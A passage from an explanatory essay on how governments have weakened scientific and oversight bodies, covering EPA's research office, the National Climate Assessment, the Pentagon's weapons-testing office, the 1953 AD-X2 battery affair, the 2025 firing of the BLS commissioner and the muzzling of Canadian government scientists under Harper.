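The first concerns staffing. The law requires EPA to keep enough staff for its legal duties, and it specifically cites an older statute that calls for "a separately identified program of continuing, long-term environmental research and development". The letter's signatories argue that only the research office could run such a programme, because EPA describes the new office's work as practical projects for the agency's immediate needs. EPA could reply that the statute requires a programme but doesn't name an office to run it, so several offices could run it together. That reply would be more convincing if EPA had published a long-term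 research plan for the new structure. According to the letter, EPA had not even told the public which laboratories were still running.

The second argument is about "reprogramming", the term for moving appropriated money or staff to a different use. The law's definition covers eliminating a programme and relocating employees. In an accompanying explanation, Congress applies the term to any reorganisation that affects ten people or 10 percent of an office, whichever is less. Congress also says that an agency should reprogramme only in an unforeseen situation, when waiting for the next budget would cause real loss or damage. Reassigning 132 people exceeds the threshold, and EPA had announced the closure the previous July, so it is hard to call the situation unforeseen.

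Even if the opponents are right, they may struggle to enforce this. They asked the committees to disapprove the plan, but the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law, so a committee's disapproval probably doesn't bind an agency. The two committees had also taken opposite positions on the reorganisation in 2025. Agencies usually respect a committee's objection because the committee writes their next budget, but the threat of a smaller budget has little force when the president has asked Congress to cut the agency in half.

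A court order to restore the office would also have limited effect, because most of the scientists had already left it by February 2026. The 2026 law came too late to keep the office intact, and Congress would now have to pay EPA to rebuild it.

### The National Climate Assessment

A body with a small staff can also be vulnerable. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to send Congress a scientific assessment of climate change at least every four years. This National Climate Assessment covers effects on farming, health, water and other areas, and projects trends 25 to 100 years ahead. City planners and insurers use it to judge the risk of floods and heat waves. Administrations of both parties have missed the deadline, publishing five editions in 36 years.

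The first Trump administration released the main volume of the fourth edition on 23 November 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. It warned that climate change could cost parts of the economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2100. Trump said he didn't believe it, and the White House complained that the report relied too much on the most extreme scenario. But officials who worked on it said nobody had interfered with the text. The fifth edition came out in 2023 under President Biden.

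The assessment costs little because many of its authors are volunteers or have other government jobs, but it needs a small permanent staff to coordinate more than a dozen agencies and handle several rounds of review. Most of the staff worked under a five-year contract between NASA and the consulting firm ICF International. NASA cancelled the contract in April 2025, though it was due to run until spring 2026, according to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*. On 28 April the administration dismissed all of the roughly 400 people writing the sixth edition, telling them it was re-evaluating the report. That summer it also took the fifth edition offline.

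Congress had not voted on any of this, and the 1990 act still required a report but did not specify who had to write it. In December 2025 the administration invited a group of researchers known for their scepticism about climate change to start the report again. The same group had written a report for the Energy Department that the administration used to justify revoking the "endangerment finding", EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases harm human health. Several scientific reviews found the Energy Department report misleading, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

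Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the administration had rebuilt the office behind the assessment by July 2026. Its new head is Matthew Wielicki, a former geochemist at the University of Alabama who has called climate change an "imaginary problem". Eos reported that a White House spokesperson told Politico the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science".

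Wielicki's office first tried to change the existing edition. On 25 August 2026 it proposed an amendment to the fifth assessment, with public comments due by 9 September. The amendment concerned the most extreme scenarios, which the White House had complained about in 2018. In the best known of these, RCP8.5, greenhouse gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. The proposal followed a statement by UN scientists earlier in 2026 that a worst-case scenario was not plausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026).

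The administration's criticism of the scenario has some merit. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, asked Wielicki to withdraw the amendment but agreed that nobody should treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, Kopp (2026) cites projections with a median of 5.1 watts per square metre in 2100 and only a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding 8.5. He notes that the assessment already labels RCP8.5 "Very High", and that its "Very Low" scenario is even less likely.

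Kopp mainly objects to the amendment's claim that an implausible scenario has no use for policy. Engineers design flood defences for storms they don't expect in a typical year. Extreme scenarios also help scientists study a given amount of warming, whatever path leads there. To study what happens at 4°C, researchers need climate models that reach 4°C before 2100, and more models do so when emissions are very high. Kopp cites one estimate of warming under current trends with a median of 2.8°C and a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 3.9°C, so 4°C is just above that range. Deleting the extreme runs would remove much of the evidence about an outcome that planners can't yet rule out.

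*A response from former USGCRP leaders* (Climate.us, 2026) says that nobody told the fifth edition's authors which science to use. The sixth edition has to review new research anyway, so it could have covered the dispute over RCP8.5 as an ordinary subject.

It also can't explain why the administration dismissed the sixth edition's authors in April 2025, well before the UN scientists' statement and before those authors had published anything. The fifth edition was 17 months old by then. According to Eos (2025), OMB's director, Russell Vought, had previously recommended abandoning the assessment and firing scientists who had worked on earlier editions. The dismissals came from standing hostility to the subject. Trump may still have been annoyed by the 2018 report, but his first administration left the programme running for two years after it.

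Unlike the other actions, the amendment targets conclusions that the government has already published. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) argue in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the amendment would weaken the assessment's role in federal policy and planning. Federal officials who wanted to ignore the assessment's warnings could cite the amendment as the government's own correction.

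### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The 2025 cut to the Pentagon's testing office came within weeks of a decision that senior officials disliked. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The director's office checks whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. It approves test plans and reports results to the defence secretary and Congress, but it can't stop the military from buying a weapon that fails.

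On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support, which affected 100 to 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

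Estimates of the cut differ because they count different things. Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) gives the number of staff, including military personnel. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO counted authorised civilian posts, 106 of which were filled.

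| What the figure counts | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 46 | 51% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts | 106 | At most 30 | At least 72% |

GAO's figures include administrative staff, which may be why its civilian count is higher than the total in the first row. By any of these counts, the office lost a far larger share of its staff than the 5 to 8 percent the Pentagon planned to cut from its overall civilian workforce.

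The savings estimate is hard to reproduce. Suppose each person cost $300,000 a year, an invented but generous figure. Removing 96 civilian posts and 200 contractors would then save:

296 × $300,000 ≈ $89 million

Most of the claimed $300 million would have to come from something else, such as spending on tests and data. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for the analysis behind the figure. They wrote that the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation as of May 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

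### The link to Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defence system for the United States, which he said would cost $175 billion and be ready before the end of his term. In late April 2025 the testing office circulated a memo adding Golden Dome to the programmes it would oversee. Bertrand reported for CNN, in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, that days later Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was looking for cuts across the government, asked to meet the office. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for work on Golden Dome. DOGE's representatives seemed surprised at how much of the office's work the law required. Hegseth ordered the cut to the office about a month after the memo.

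The office had little choice about overseeing Golden Dome, because by law it oversees any programme with development costs above $525 million, and Golden Dome's announced cost was more than 300 times that. But officials worried that testing would make the project slower and more expensive, and took their concerns to the White House. One of Defense News' sources said the office learned that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The sources described the decision to oversee Golden Dome as the final provocation after years of friction between the office and the armed services.

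The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the cut had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and was meant to remove duplication. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said it "appears retaliatory".

The evidence for a link is good but not conclusive. Both news organisations relied on anonymous officials, and their sources may have overlapped. Anyone in the testing office also had a reason to make the cut look sinister. The services had complained for years that the office delayed their programmes, so a defence secretary who wanted weapons faster might have cut it anyway. Former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the change could speed up delivery but weaken independent oversight. Still, the stated reason doesn't fit well with what happened. If Hegseth wanted to remove work that the law didn't require, he could have ended that work and kept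 enough people for the rest.

The cut also appears to have gone further than that. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Warren that the office was overseeing 251 programmes. Two days later it posted a list without 94 of them, according to a later letter from her office. The dropped programmes included several space and missile defence efforts that could be linked to Golden Dome. GAO counted a similar reduction, from 265 programmes to 173.

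GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee even the shorter list. The office's staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. They had also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons efforts, and its staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid testing.

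Congress had tried to limit the damage by requiring the defence secretary, in the FY2026 defence policy law, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Like the staffing rule for EPA, this came after the experienced people had gone, and even a larger budget can't quickly replace specialists in fields such as electronic warfare.

By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon feared that enemies could use AI to exploit the information, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026). The concern has some basis, since a program that can read decades of reports at once might find weaknesses that no single report reveals. But the Pentagon had already cleared the reports for release, and the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.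 Restricting future reports would have been a more natural response, because adversaries have had years to copy the old ones.

Of the cases in this section, this one is the most closely connected to a specific act by the body. The testing office had said it would examine Golden Dome, but it hadn't yet found anything about the programme, which barely existed. If the sources are right, the cut was an attempt to prevent an unwelcome finding. The office's staff would learn much the same lesson as from retaliation, except that to protect themselves they would have to avoid testing the president's favourite programmes at all, because keeping their reports mild wouldn't be enough.

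### The inspectors general's council

Withholding money is quicker than any of these methods, because OMB can do it without ordering layoffs. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency is the joint body of the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. It trains their staff, handles complaints against inspectors general and runs Oversight.gov, which collects their reports. The council gets most of its money from the inspectors general's own budgets, but can't spend that money until OMB releases it.

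In late September 2025 OMB told the council that it would not release money for the fiscal year starting on 1 October. Oversight.gov went offline that day, along with websites the council hosted for several inspectors general, including pages where people could report fraud. A government shutdown began at the same time, but OMB had already announced its decision and had made it for other reasons. OMB's spokesman said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan, and that some had lied to the public.

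OMB released part of the council's money after two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected. Collins chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, so OMB had more reason to listen to her than EPA had to listen to 86 outside groups. The money was also easier to restore than a research office. The websites could return within days because nobody had dismantled the inspectors general's offices.

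OMB's reason was unusually close to an admission of retaliation. OMB accused inspectors general of lying, which is a complaint about what they had reported, and didn't claim to be saving money or removing duplication. But it named no report, and the council it punished trains and supports inspectors general of every political background. Trump had also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office, before they could have reported on his new administration. Withholding the money therefore fits an existing hostility to independent oversight better than anger at one result.

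Paul Martin was the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency that the administration was dismantling. On 10 February 2025, his office reported that staff cuts and a freeze on aid had weakened its ability to track $8.2 billion in unspent humanitarian money. The White House fired him the next day.

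## Dismissing the head: the Bureau of Standards in 1953 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025

Dismissing the head of a body doesn't require a vote, layoff notices or a plan for moving laboratories. The Senate may have to confirm a permanent successor, but an acting head can run the body for a long time first. The White House removed the foreign aid agency's inspector general with just a letter, sent the day after his office published an unwelcome report.

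A dismissal leaves the budget and nearly all the staff in place, so it mainly affects the remaining staff and the next head. The new head knows which result got the last one fired, and can avoid being fired for the same reason by dropping a subject, delaying a report or moving money to safer work. The reason is obvious if the president fires the director on the day a report comes out. A budget cut frightens people too, but staff at a body that publishes a hundred reports a year may not be able to tell which one provoked it.

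Administrations also have ordinary reasons to replace agency heads, and new ones often do. A dismissal is easier to reverse than a closure because the laboratories and staff are still there, and scientists managed to get a dismissal reversed in 1953.

### A battery additive that did nothing

The National Bureau of Standards is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST houses the AI testing unit CAISSI, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and has also had leadership changes. In 1952 the bureau spent about $25,000, or 0.05 percent of its budget, on tests for agencies that police false advertising and mail fraud, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history.

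One of the products was AD-X2, a powder that Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, California, sold as a treatment for worn-out car batteries. If a lead-acid battery stands discharged for a long time, hard lead sulfate crystals grow on its plates and make it difficult to charge. Ritchie said AD-X2 would reverse this. The bureau's chemists found that it was mostly magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt). The bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped.

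Ritchie had a real grievance at first. The bureau condemned such additives as a class and refused to make an exception for his, AD-X2, saying it didn't test commercial products at a maker's request. But it had quietly tested AD-X2 in 1949. Although its policy was not to condemn brands, in 1950 it let the National Better Business Bureau, a private group that campaigned against false advertising, name AD-X2 in a bulletin. Ritchie got his distributors to complain to Congress, and 28 senators wrote to the Bureau of Standards in the second half of 1951.

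Allen Astin, who became acting director that autumn, tried to settle the matter in 1952 with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. Bureau staff numbered a set of batteries and put AD-X2 in a randomly chosen half. Only Astin knew which were which, so the scientists taking the measurements couldn't favour either group. A panel that included Ritchie's experts then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries, and could not tell them apart. Sorting all ten correctly would have been good evidence for Ritchie, because someone who was guessing, but knew there were five of each, would do it only once in 252 tries.

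The untreated batteries mattered because AD-X2 had thousands of satisfied customers. The product's instructions told them to clean the battery's posts, top up the fluid and charge it slowly. The historian Joseph Martin (2025) notes that these steps were likely to improve a weak battery on their own. Without a comparison group, the bureau would have seen the same improvement the customers did.

Ritchie rejected the result because the bureau had changed his procedure for diluting the battery acid. Under his procedure, testers were to replace some of the acid with water whenever its density rose above 1.280 times that of water. The bureau objected that AD-X2 itself makes the acid slightly denser, so testers would have diluted the treated batteries more often than the others and could not have separated the effect of the powder from that of the water. Astin thought Ritchie had agreed to a limit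 of 1.325, with every battery on a charging line diluted if enough of them exceeded it, but neither man had put this in writing. Ritchie called the change "a ruinous deviation" and complained of nine others.

Ritchie got unexpected help in December 1952 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where a team had tested AD-X2 for the Senate's small business committee. The committee issued a press release in which Keith Laidler, a chemist who had worked for him, said that the tests proved the product valuable "beyond reasonable doubt". The release left out a comment from a member of the MIT team, who could not say that the effects would benefit a battery in normal use. When the bureau repeated the work, it confirmed only one of MIT's eight findings. Treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging, but only in acid much weaker than a car battery normally contains.

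### Astin's removal and return

On 24 February 1953 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders, marked "Fraudulent". It stopped three days later, after Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, intervened. Weeks had been on the board of a company that spent $1,300 replacing a battery, after which AD-X2's promoters got the old one working again. He asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate the bureau. Sheaffer worked closely with Ritchie, ordered the bureau to stop sending out information on additives, and recommended firing Astin.

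Sheaffer asked Astin for his resignation on 24 March, before Astin had managed to meet Weeks. The director served at the president's pleasure, without civil service protection, but no administration had ever asked a director to resign.

Weeks had a reasonable concern. A finding by the bureau could lead other agencies to stop a small company's advertising and mail, and the company might not be able to afford experts to contest it. But he could have ordered an outside review before removing anyone, and Astin had already proposed one in writing. Weeks instead told senators on 31 March that the bureau was not objective enough, because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". He was replacing officials throughout the department and may have seen Astin's removal as a routine part of that. But he defended the dismissal by criticising the AD-X2 work, so there is little doubt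 that the finding led to it.

Scientists reacted within days. On 3 April, employees found two dozen carnations at the gates with a card "in memory of" Astin, according to History Today's *AD-X2*. The American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists protested, and as many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to quit. Many of its scientists designed missiles and fuses for the military, which was still fighting in Korea. The head of the military work warned that the divisions doing it could become useless in less than a year.

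The most effective pressure came from Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks wanted the Academy to examine the battery tests, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Weeks gave in on 17 April, a day before Astin was due to leave. He made the reinstatement permanent in August, after he asked the bureau's outside visiting committee to suggest possible directors and it unanimously favored Astin.

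The Academy's panel of ten scientists and engineers reported on 30 October. It judged the bureau's battery testing excellent and AD-X2 "without merit". Astin had got his job back two months earlier, which supports Martin's argument that the scientists won politically, by organising, and not on the strength of their facts.

The senators who questioned Astin in June weren't persuaded by the facts. Edward Thye, the Minnesota Republican who chaired the hearings, could not believe that businessmen who kept reordering AD-X2 were all fools. Astin answered that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half of his vehicles and compared them with the rest. In July 1953 the bureau began a field test of its own. Its staff put an additive in three of six cells in the building's power supply and returned all six to service. After ten and a half years the treated cells held 3.5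 percent as much charge as the others. Six cells are too few to prove that the additive did harm, but the result does not support the theory that it worked outside the laboratory.

Ritchie stayed in business. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order in August 1953 for lack of proof that he meant to deceive, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956.

It is hard to find a budget cut that resulted from the affair. The bureau's own appropriation was already shrinking in the early 1950s, and 80 percent of its FY1952 budget came from the military, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. In September 1953 the Army and Navy took over its missile and fuse work, along with 2,000 employees. NIST attributes the transfer partly to AD-X2, because it was recommended by a second outside committee that Weeks had set up during the controversy. But the committee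 recommended it because weapons work had outgrown the bureau's other work, and it also urged more spending on basic research.

The change in the bureau's duties is easier to connect to the finding. Weeks withdrew its circular on battery additives, and the department apparently never lifted the ban. The bureau later stopped testing commercial products. Astin stayed until 1969, but under him the bureau moved away from the kind of work that had got him fired. The federal health research agency similarly stopped writing guidelines after its dispute with spine surgeons.

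### The jobs report of 1 August 2025

At 8:30 that morning the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate for May by 125,000 jobs, to 19,000, and for June by 133,000, to 14,000. Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner, had already briefed the White House and the labor secretary.

That afternoon, at a staff gathering, she saw an email from a reporter asking about the president's threat to fire her. She began planning a response, then found a termination letter from the White House personnel office. In an interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, she said she had assumed it was only a threat, because firing a chief statistician damages trust in a country's data and someone would surely tell Trump that.

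Trump wrote that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were rigged to make him look bad. He pointed out that the bureau had once overstated job growth by about 818,000. The bureau had found that error itself, in its yearly comparison with employers' tax records, and had announced it in August 2024, less than three months before the election. That timing is hard to reconcile with an attempt to help Harris. The administration has never produced evidence of manipulation.

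A commissioner would find it very hard to fake the figures. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, explained that hundreds of analysts construct the estimates and about 40 people finalise them. The commissioner first sees the numbers on the Wednesday before a Friday release, when they are already complete, so dozens of people would know if the commissioner ordered a change. Michael Strain, an economist at the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, gives Beach's account in an essay reprinted in the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025).

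Commissioners have more influence over slower decisions, such as which surveys to shrink and when to adopt a new method. That influence is a good reason to care who holds the post, but it can't explain a single bad jobs report.

### Why the numbers change

Each month BLS asks a sample of employers how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. Some reply late, so the bureau publishes a first estimate without them and revises it in each of the next two months as more answers arrive. It also has to estimate the jobs at firms that have just opened or closed, and adjust for seasonal hiring. If the bureau waited until August to publish a figure for May, the Federal Reserve would have to set interest rates all summer without it.

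The monthly figure is also a small difference between two very large numbers. There were about 158.5 million payroll jobs in August 2025. As a share of that total, the revision to May was:

125,000 ÷ 158,500,000 ≈ 0.08 percent

So an error that hardly affects the total can remove most of a month's reported growth. The revisions were large but had precedents. Strain counted ten downward and 26 upward revisions of more than 100,000 jobs in the previous three decades.

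The data do have problems. McEntarfer herself says households and businesses have become harder to reach and survey costs are rising faster than the budget. When fewer firms reply promptly, the first estimate depends more on those that do, and they may not be typical. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, defended McEntarfer but thought it fair to ask whether the bureau's methods needed work.

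McEntarfer wants to take more wage data from tax and unemployment insurance records and use surveys only for what records cannot show, such as whether a person without a job is looking for one. She had worked on modernising data for at least 15 years, so firing her was a poor way to fix the response rates. Early in 2025 she had hoped that the Department of Government Efficiency would help with several AI projects. By her account, its representative wanted to replace the statisticians with AI but could not explain how.

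### A new commissioner and a smaller staff

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had proposed publishing jobs data quarterly, to succeed her. Several Republican senators refused to meet him, and the White House withdrew the nomination, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026). Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

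*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, Reuters, 2026) reports that the Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on dozens of nominees. A few hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Over the previous year, it had also reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. The dismissal had evidently not made the staff produce more favourable figures, if that was its purpose.

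The bureau was still under an acting head when it published those revisions, so they are weak evidence of how Matsumoto will behave. He told senators that career staff would have to approve any change in method, and that the bureau would announce it in advance along with the supporting research. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, welcomed his appointment but remained worried about a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, which will make an estimated 50,000 federal employees easier to fire. If it covers statisticians, a president could remove the people who finalise the numbers, as well as the commissioner.

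Staff losses may harm the data more than the dismissal did. By February 2026 the bureau had lost between 20 and nearly 25 percent of its staff, and 13 of its 35 listed leadership posts were empty. Groshen told Bloomberg Tax that economists with doctorates were collecting data, normally a job for field staff. The bureau shrank the sample behind the Consumer Price Index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because that autumn's government shutdown prevented the survey. In August 2026 Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour policy, was pressing for a hearing on the staff losses, according to *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026).

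The July 2025 report did not cause most of this. The administration had already been offering buyouts and freezing hiring across the government for months. The bureau's budget, $704 million in FY2025, had been nearly flat for more than a decade under presidents of both parties. But a bureau with fewer people and smaller samples will tend to publish less reliable first estimates, and a future president who wants to fire a commissioner could cite the resulting larger revisions as a reason.

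### What the dismissal may have cost

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the monetary cost of the loss of trust. The paper is not entirely independent of the case, because two co-authors, Groshen and Strain, had publicly defended the bureau, and McEntarfer commented on a draft.

They start from a daily index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures the share of US newspaper articles that use terms related to that subject. The index averaged 251.2 in the week of 25 to 31 July and 378.0 in the week of 1 to 7 August, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50%. They chose single weeks so that each window would contain the same days of the week and exclude trade news earlier in July and a controversy at the Federal Reserve later in August.

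Some of the rise must have come from the jobs report itself. To remove that part, they looked at how the index had moved around earlier reports, going back to 1985, and fitted a line:

change in ln(index) = −0.25 + 0.023 × ln(jobs revised)

For 258,000 jobs this gives about 0.04, so revisions of this size would normally go with a rise of around 4 percent. The adjustment subtracts 8.4 points, leaving 118.4.

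Other events that week included the resignation of Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, which she announced on the afternoon of 1 August. To estimate how much of the rise was due to McEntarfer's dismissal, Bloom and colleagues searched Google News for the week after it. They found 400 articles that named McEntarfer and 168 that named Kugler, so a generous estimate attributes 70 percent of the rise to the dismissal. For their preferred estimate, they counted 253 articles containing the word "uncertainty", of which 47, or 18.6 percent, also mentioned McEntarfer or the bureau. Applying that share to the 118.4-point rise gives 22.0 points.

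To convert points into money they used a 2016 study, of which Bloom was also an author. It estimated that industrial production falls by 1.1 percent when the monthly index rises by 90 points. They assumed that a smaller rise has a proportionally smaller effect, that this one lasted a week, and that the whole economy shrinks by the same percentage as industry. With annual output of $31.1 trillion:

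(22.0 ÷ 90) × 1.1% × (12 ÷ 52) × $31.1 trillion ≈ $19.3 billion

Dividing by the bureau's $704 million budget gives about $27 of lost output per dollar, which they round down to $25.

| How much of the rise is due to the dismissal | Points | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, after adjusting for the revisions | 118.4 | $103.9 billion |
| 70 percent (articles naming McEntarfer or Kugler) | 83.4 | $73.2 billion |
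| 18.6 percent (articles mentioning uncertainty) | 22.0 | $19.3 billion |

The attribution to the dismissal is one of the weakest steps. An article that mentions both the bureau and uncertainty may be about the weak jobs report, not McEntarfer. Trump had also ordered new tariff rates for dozens of countries on 31 July, which probably raised the index during the week measured. The 18.6 percent share is supposed to exclude such events, but counting words can't show what made people uncertain.

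The step from industry to the whole economy is just as doubtful, because factories and mines usually cut back more sharply in bad times than the services that make up most of US output. In the same 2016 study, employment falls by only 0.35 percent, about a third as much as industrial production. If total output fell in line with employment rather than industrial production, the loss would be about $6 billion, or $9 per budget dollar.

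Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. If companies postponed some spending for a week and then caught up, the lasting loss could be close to zero. If they distrusted the figures for a full month, the same method gives a loss of $83.6 billion. Bloom and colleagues argue that part of the loss is probably permanent, since a company that drops a research or training project may never return to it.

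The ratio of $25 to $1 compares the cost of losing some trust in the bureau with the bureau's entire budget. It doesn't mean that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25. Trump damaged trust in the bureau without changing its budget, and Congress couldn't necessarily restore that trust by raising the budget.

The evidence that something unusual happened is stronger than the evidence for the dollar figure. The rise in the index was the fifth largest around any of 482 jobs reports, and major newspapers put the dismissal on their front pages. Even a slight loss of confidence could plausibly cost more than the bureau does, but only if companies didn't quickly make up the spending they had put off.

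### Who defended them, and who could check

The American Statistical Association collected 23 statements in McEntarfer's defence, from organisations including the American Economic Association, the Royal Statistical Society in Britain and the American Enterprise Institute. Beach, a Trump appointee, also vouched for the process, but McEntarfer was not reinstated.

Astin's supporters had more to bargain with. Weeks needed the Academy's help to carry out the review he had promised the Senate, and the military needed the bureau's weapons scientists, who had well-paid offers from industry. Weeks was a cabinet secretary whose staff disagreed about the dismissal, so he could retreat without embarrassing the president. In 2025 the president himself made the decision and announced it publicly, leaving nobody higher to appeal to. Senators did have power over the choice of a successor, and some Republicans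 used it to stop Antoni's nomination.

The battery tests were also much easier to check than the jobs survey. Anyone with a laboratory could buy AD-X2 and a few dozen batteries, as MIT did. MIT's results caused confusion at first, but the bureau could repeat the experiments and find out within weeks why the results differed. No outsider can repeat the jobs survey, because employers answer it in confidence and nobody else has a comparable sample. Private companies publish employment estimates, but they often calibrate them against the official figures.

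Outside experts could therefore defend the July 2025 report only indirectly, by explaining who handles the numbers and by comparing the revisions with earlier ones. The best check on the survey comes from the tax records that nearly all employers file, but those arrive months later, and BLS itself compares them with the survey.

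## Controlling what scientists may say: Canada under the Harper government

Stephen Harper, a Conservative, was prime minister of Canada from February 2006 to November 2015. His government had many disputes with federal scientists and statisticians but rarely needed to dismiss anyone over them, because it controlled their departments and budgets. Harper had no majority in the House of Commons until May 2011, but even before then the opposition parties had little influence over a department's press office. The deepest cuts to research came in spring 2012, a year after he won his majority.

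New rules on press interviews made those cuts easier to carry out, because the people who best understood why a laboratory mattered usually worked there and couldn't defend it in the press without permission.

### From a reporter's call to an approved answer

The government introduced a communications protocol in August 2006. Environment Canada, the department that employs the country's weather forecasters and many of its climate scientists, then wrote its own detailed rules. They appear in a slide presentation, *Media Relations Protocol*, which DeSmog's *Environment Canada's Muzzle Mandate Available for Viewing* (2008) dates to 14 November 2007. Until then, reporters had phoned the scientists directly, and headquarters didn't know who was talking to the press. According to the presentation, interviews "sometimes result in surprises to Minister and Senior Management".

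Under the new rules, a scientist who received a reporter's call had to tell a supervisor and contact the media relations staff at headquarters. Those staff and the scientist then decided whether the scientist would reply using "approved lines", a press officer would reply instead, or media relations would pass the call to the minister's office or another department. In many cases the reporter also had to submit written questions, and the scientist needed a supervisor's approval for the written answers before any interview. A reporter with a same-day deadline often couldn't wait that long, so the department could keep a scientist out of a story without refusing the interview.

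According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Canada Quashing Climate Science* (2010), rules that came to light that year required political appointees at ministerial level to approve statements about climate science or the oil sands, Canada's largest oil deposits.

Critics later collected examples, and *Canada to probe alleged 'muzzling' of scientists* (2013) lists three from a University of Victoria report, involving research on prehistoric floods, Arctic ozone and snow. Scott Dallimore of Natural Resources Canada had co-written a paper about a flood that swept across northern Canada about 13,000 years ago. He needed clearance from the minister's office to discuss it, and the clearance came after reporters' deadlines had passed. When the *Ottawa Citizen* asked about a snowfall study that the National Research Council was running with NASA, NASA provided a scientist within about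 15 minutes. The council provided only a written statement, after 11 officials had exchanged some 50 pages of emails.

These two cases look like the result of a slow and nervous bureaucracy, since research on an ice-age flood can't have embarrassed anyone in government. The ozone case is more suspicious. David Tarasick, an Environment Canada scientist, co-wrote a 2011 paper on a record loss of ozone over the Arctic while the department was planning to reduce its ozone monitoring. The department had warned him that it might eliminate his job, and it kept him from giving interviews for about two weeks after the paper came out.

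Two other restrictions concerned climate change. De Souza (2012) reported on a memo suggesting that Environment Canada didn't want its scientists to actively promote an assessment of "extreme events". In 2014 the department confirmed that its forecasters should not answer questions about climate change. A spokesman told De Souza that forecasters were experts in severe weather and that a climatologist would take questions about long-term trends, according to UPI (2014).

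That division of labour is sensible if the climatologist is free to speak to reporters. Much of the protocol is also ordinary. Most civil services have similar rules against staff giving personal opinions on government policy or disclosing their advice to ministers. A central press office can help a reporter find the right expert, and according to the presentation, scientists would still be "encouraged to speak directly to the results of their work".

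### The effect on press coverage

An Environment Canada employee leaked an internal analysis of what happened next. Four prominent scientists who regularly spoke for the government on climate had appeared in 99 newspaper clippings in the first nine months of 2007, before the protocol. In the same months of 2008 they appeared in 12, according to Global News' *Climate-change scientists feel 'muzzled' by Ottawa*. The fall was:

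1 − 12/99 ≈ 88 percent

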